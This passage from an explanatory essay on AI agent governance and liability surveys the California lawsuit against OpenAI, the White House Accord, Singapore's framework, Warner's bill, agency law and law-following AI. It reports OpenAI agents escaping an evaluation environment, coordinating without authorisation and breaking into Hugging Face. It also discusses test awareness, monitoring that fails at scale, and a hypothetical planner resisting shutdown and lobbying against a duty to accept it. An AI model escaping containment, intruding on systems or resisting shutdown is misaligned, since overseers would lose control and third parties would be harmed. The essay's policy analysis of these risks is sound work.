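Negligence law avoids this problem because it has never required the defendant to intend the harm. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). That allegation doesn't depend on whether the agents had intentions, or on whether SB 53 obliged OpenAI to report the attack.

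Much may depend on what OpenAI knew and when. OpenAI says agents had been using message boards since May. If staff noticed at the time, it would be hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen unauthorised coordination in July. If they found the earlier boards only while investigating the attack, OpenAI's position is better, though California could reply that it should have looked. Even if OpenAI knew or should have known about the boards, that would not necessarily mean it could have foreseen a break-in at another company, which is quite different from using a message board.

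Scholars disagree about how far courts can extend existing liability law. Maarten Herbosch argues, in an article summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, that the law needs only modest refinement. Courts could treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. They already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases, where it may be unclear whether the patient would have recovered with better treatment. By contrast, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. The gap for developers matters because a developer is often the only company that could change an agent's behaviour at its source.

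### The accord and the name

The federal government has also asked AI companies for voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

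Zweifel-Keegan notes that the FTC can enforce such promises, so they may be less voluntary than they look. A company that publicly promises an outside audit and never has one may be deceiving its customers, which the FTC can already punish. But a vague promise is easy to keep, so the accord's value depends mostly on the standards due in January. If those standards cover how companies isolate agents during tests, auditors could examine systems that no customer has used, which consumer law would normally reach only after something had gone wrong.

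Despite its title, the accord doesn't single out superintelligence. Under an executive order issued the same day, federal agencies must call all AI "Super Intelligence", but the legal definition of AI and everyone's legal duties stay the same, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. The official term now covers both spam filters and hypothetical systems that plan far better than people. Anyone who wants separate rules for such systems will need a different term, or a definition that clearly distinguishes them from the other AI covered by the official one.

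### Singapore's framework

Singapore released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. Raji and Bashir (2026) quote its definition in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*. The definition includes a caveat that there is no consensus on what an agent is, then lists common features, chiefly some independent planning and action "over multiple steps to achieve a user-defined goal". This definition is loose, but the framework is voluntary, so a company unsure whether its system counts as an agent loses little by following it. A ban that used the same definition would lead to lawsuits over which systems it covered.

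The framework mainly addresses organisations that deploy agents. It asks them to restrict each agent's tools, data and autonomy before deploying it, and to decide which steps need a person's approval. It also asks them to test and monitor the agent, and to give its users the information and training they need. For the Lisbon trip, the agent would have needed the traveller's approval before making a non-refundable payment, and the traveller would probably have noticed the wrong week.

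Raji and Bashir write that Singapore's framework appears to be the only formal one specifically for agents, and that neither the EU nor the United States has one. Whether they are right depends on whether the CMA's guidance counts, since it covers only agents but explains existing duties rather than creating new ones. The practical advice in Singapore's framework and the CMA's guidance may look much the same to a company. Both advise limiting what the agent can do, telling users about the limits, and giving people a say before anything important happens.

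### A bill for consumer agents

The nearest American equivalent is only a bill, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which would create a binding federal framework for agents that consumers use. According to The Regulatory Review, an agent would need authorisation from the user that is documented, limited in scope and revocable. Its actions would also have to leave a record. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would identify technical standards for matters such as how an agent proves its identity to a website.

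Warner's bill would help the traveller in a dispute. If the authorisation covered only 10 to 17 May and the agent booked 17 to 24 May, the record would show that the agent had exceeded its authority. At present, the traveller might have only a chat history, and the company might hold all the other evidence.

The bill would not have applied to the July attack. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal evaluation, no consumer had authorised them, and they damaged a company that had no contract with them. A rule for all agents that act on outside computers would have covered them, but it would also cover many harmless programs. Warner's narrower scope makes sense for protecting shoppers, but it excludes the agents that have caused the most alarm.

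### Agents in the older sense

Legal theory about agents long predates AI. In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the "principal", and under that person's control. Estate agents and company directors are examples. Economists study the same relationship as the principal-agent problem, which arises because the principal wants a job done well but the agent has their own interests and usually knows more about the job.

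Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies both bodies of thought to AI. He starts from a marked difference between language models, which he calls "copilots", and agents, which he calls "autopilots". His example is a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Three old problems appear at once:

- **Unequal information.** The agent may have compared thousands of products and suppliers, while the user sees a bank balance. The user can't easily tell a clever purchase from a reckless one.
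- **Discretion.** The instruction doesn't mention fake reviews, counterfeit goods or borrowing money. A human manager would understand that some of these are forbidden, but the user can't be sure what the agent has inferred.
- **Loyalty.** The agent is supposed to serve the user, but somebody else built it. The Regulatory Review gives the example of a developer who sets up a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer.

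The CMA describes the first problem in almost the same terms, saying that sellers will always know far more about their agents than customers do. On the third problem, Christina Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep influencing an agent after someone else has started giving it orders. Existing agency law has no category for them, so she would adapt the duty of loyalty to cover their influence. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* similarly points out that it matters whether the developer, the deployer or the user decides how autonomous an agent is.

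### Why the usual remedies weaken

A shop owner's standard ways to keep a human manager honest are incentives (a share of the profits), monitoring (regular checks of the accounts) and enforcement (a lawsuit if the manager steals). Kolt argues that all three may fail with AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they work at unprecedented speed and scale.

Giving a manager a share of the profits works because the manager wants money. An AI agent responds to whatever its training rewarded, and a user can't change that by rewriting a contract. Promising the agent 10% of the profits might affect its behaviour, but perhaps only because people in its training text care about profits.

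The effect of scale on monitoring is easy to calculate. Suppose a human manager makes 200 pricing decisions a month, ten of them fraudulent. An owner who checks 100 at random has a better than 99.9% chance of finding at least one. If an AI agent makes 50,000 decisions and ten are fraudulent, the same 100 checks give this chance:

1 − (1 − 10/50,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

The owner could use a second AI system to check every decision. This would restore the odds of catching fraud if the second system was reliable and didn't share the first one's blind spots. Even then, someone would have to work out which decisions were fraudulent when the agent's reasons were unclear.

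The simplest problem is enforcement, because a court can't jail an agent or take its savings. It can make a company pay, and the company can then retrain or withdraw the agent, but the threat of punishment doesn't deter the agent that made the decision. Deleting one misbehaving copy wouldn't help either if thousands of others run on the same weights.

Kolt concludes that agents need new technical and legal infrastructure, built around inclusivity, visibility and liability. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl are less worried. According to The Regulatory Review, they argue that the technical systems connecting agents to their developers already constrain them, arguably more strongly than the law constrains people. They want developers to build agents that explain a plan before acting on it, so that users can catch mistakes. They have a point, because developers can cut off an agent's ability to act,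 which employers can't do to an employee. But what happened in July counts against their argument, since the agents got out of the technical environment that was supposed to constrain them.

Agency law also has a limit that Kolt's remedies can't remove. It defines an agent as someone who acts under the principal's control, with a court available if the relationship breaks down. That definition fits an embezzling manager or a biased shopping assistant, but not Cohen and colleagues' planner, which might put itself beyond the reach of both the principal and the court.

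### Agents that refuse to break the law

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law address AI agents directly. The Regulatory Review summarises their proposal for "Law-Following AIs", which would refuse to break the law even if breaking it would serve the people they work for. O'Keefe and his colleagues want developers to build agents this way for high-stakes settings. Nobody would have to translate every statute into code, because AI systems can already reason about laws written in ordinary language. A future agent might identify the relevant law, keep up with changes and ask for help in hard cases.

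They would also place legal duties on the agents themselves, without necessarily making them legal persons. This could close the gap that Ohm described, though it sounds odd because the law normally gives duties only to those who can be sued or punished. If a statute prohibited AI agents from accessing computers without permission, an intrusion would be illegal whether or not any human intended it. Courts would then have a clear standard for judging the developer, who should have built an agent that obeyed the statute. The agent wouldn't need to own property, sign contracts or appear in court for this to work.

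Such an agent would turn down fake reviews in Kolt's example, and it would have stopped short of Hugging Face. It wouldn't help the traveller, because misreading a date isn't illegal.

One difficulty with the proposal is that following the law is a trained disposition like any other, so developers face the testing dilemma when they try to confirm it. Test awareness could also lead an agent to break the law by mistake. In a hacking evaluation, breaking into computers is the assigned task, so an agent that believed a real company's servers were part of the exercise might not think any law applied.

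The second is that ordinary laws permit a great deal. The planner maximising a shipping company's market share could lawfully buy the company's suppliers, make ports dependent on its software and fund politicians who oppose restrictions on AI. Each of these would make the planner harder to switch off. Few laws address software that resists being switched off, because until recently none were needed. Legislators could add a duty to accept shutdown, and if agents followed the law, that duty would have more force than a rule that binds only companies. But the planner would also have a reason to get the duty repealed.

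People don't want agents to obey every law in every situation. An agent driving a patient to hospital might have to choose between obeying the speed limit and saving the patient. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that agents seek help in difficult cases, which is sensible when there is time to ask.

### From a wrong booking to a loss of control

The answers vary widely in the kinds of harm they could prevent or remedy. The entries below assume that companies comply with voluntary rules and that Congress passes Warner's bill as written.

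| Answer | Lisbon booking | Hugging Face break-in | Permanent loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| British consumer and data law | Probably a remedy if the seller misled the traveller | Only if it affected personal data | Very little |
| FTC and California | Possible remedy for unfair practices | Investigation and lawsuit under way | Deterrence, up to what the company can pay |
| White House Accord | Very little | Audits might have found the weak isolation | Depends on the audit standards |
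| Singapore's framework | Approval before payment | Tighter limits on access | Fewer opportunities, if the limits hold |
| AI AGENT Act | Clear record of what the traveller authorised | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Law-following AI | No help | Refusal to break in | Helps if escape is illegal and the training works |

Most of these measures deal with loss of control only by making companies more careful in general, and liability has a built-in ceiling here. Let p be the yearly chance of a disaster, H the harm it would do, W everything the company could pay, and c the yearly cost of a safeguard that would prevent it. The safeguard is worth having for society if p · H > c. It is worth having for a company that thinks only about liability if:

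p · min(H, W) > c

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, while the company responsible is worth $1 trillion. The expected harm to society is $1 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. It would save money by not buying a $300 million safeguard, even if it were certain that a court would hold it responsible. Aguirre's proposal for strict liability has the same limit, and compulsory insurance would only raise it to whatever the insurers could pay. The people who run the company may have other reasons to avoid a disaster, such as their own safety.

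The harm from the Lisbon booking is $1,800, so the ceiling doesn't matter. It probably didn't matter in July either, since a company of OpenAI's size could pay for the damage. Existing law therefore works best for the harms agents have caused so far, and gets weaker as the possible harm grows, even if every court and regulator does its job.

Preventing a loss of control takes measures that work before anyone is harmed, such as limits on access, inspection of internal tests and the power to stop a project. Singapore's framework covers limits on access, but only for organisations that choose to follow it. The accord's auditors might inspect internal tests once they have standards to apply. Cohen and colleagues want governments to be able to stop a developer from training a system if nobody can show that it would stay under control. None of the American or British measures described here would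 give officials that power.
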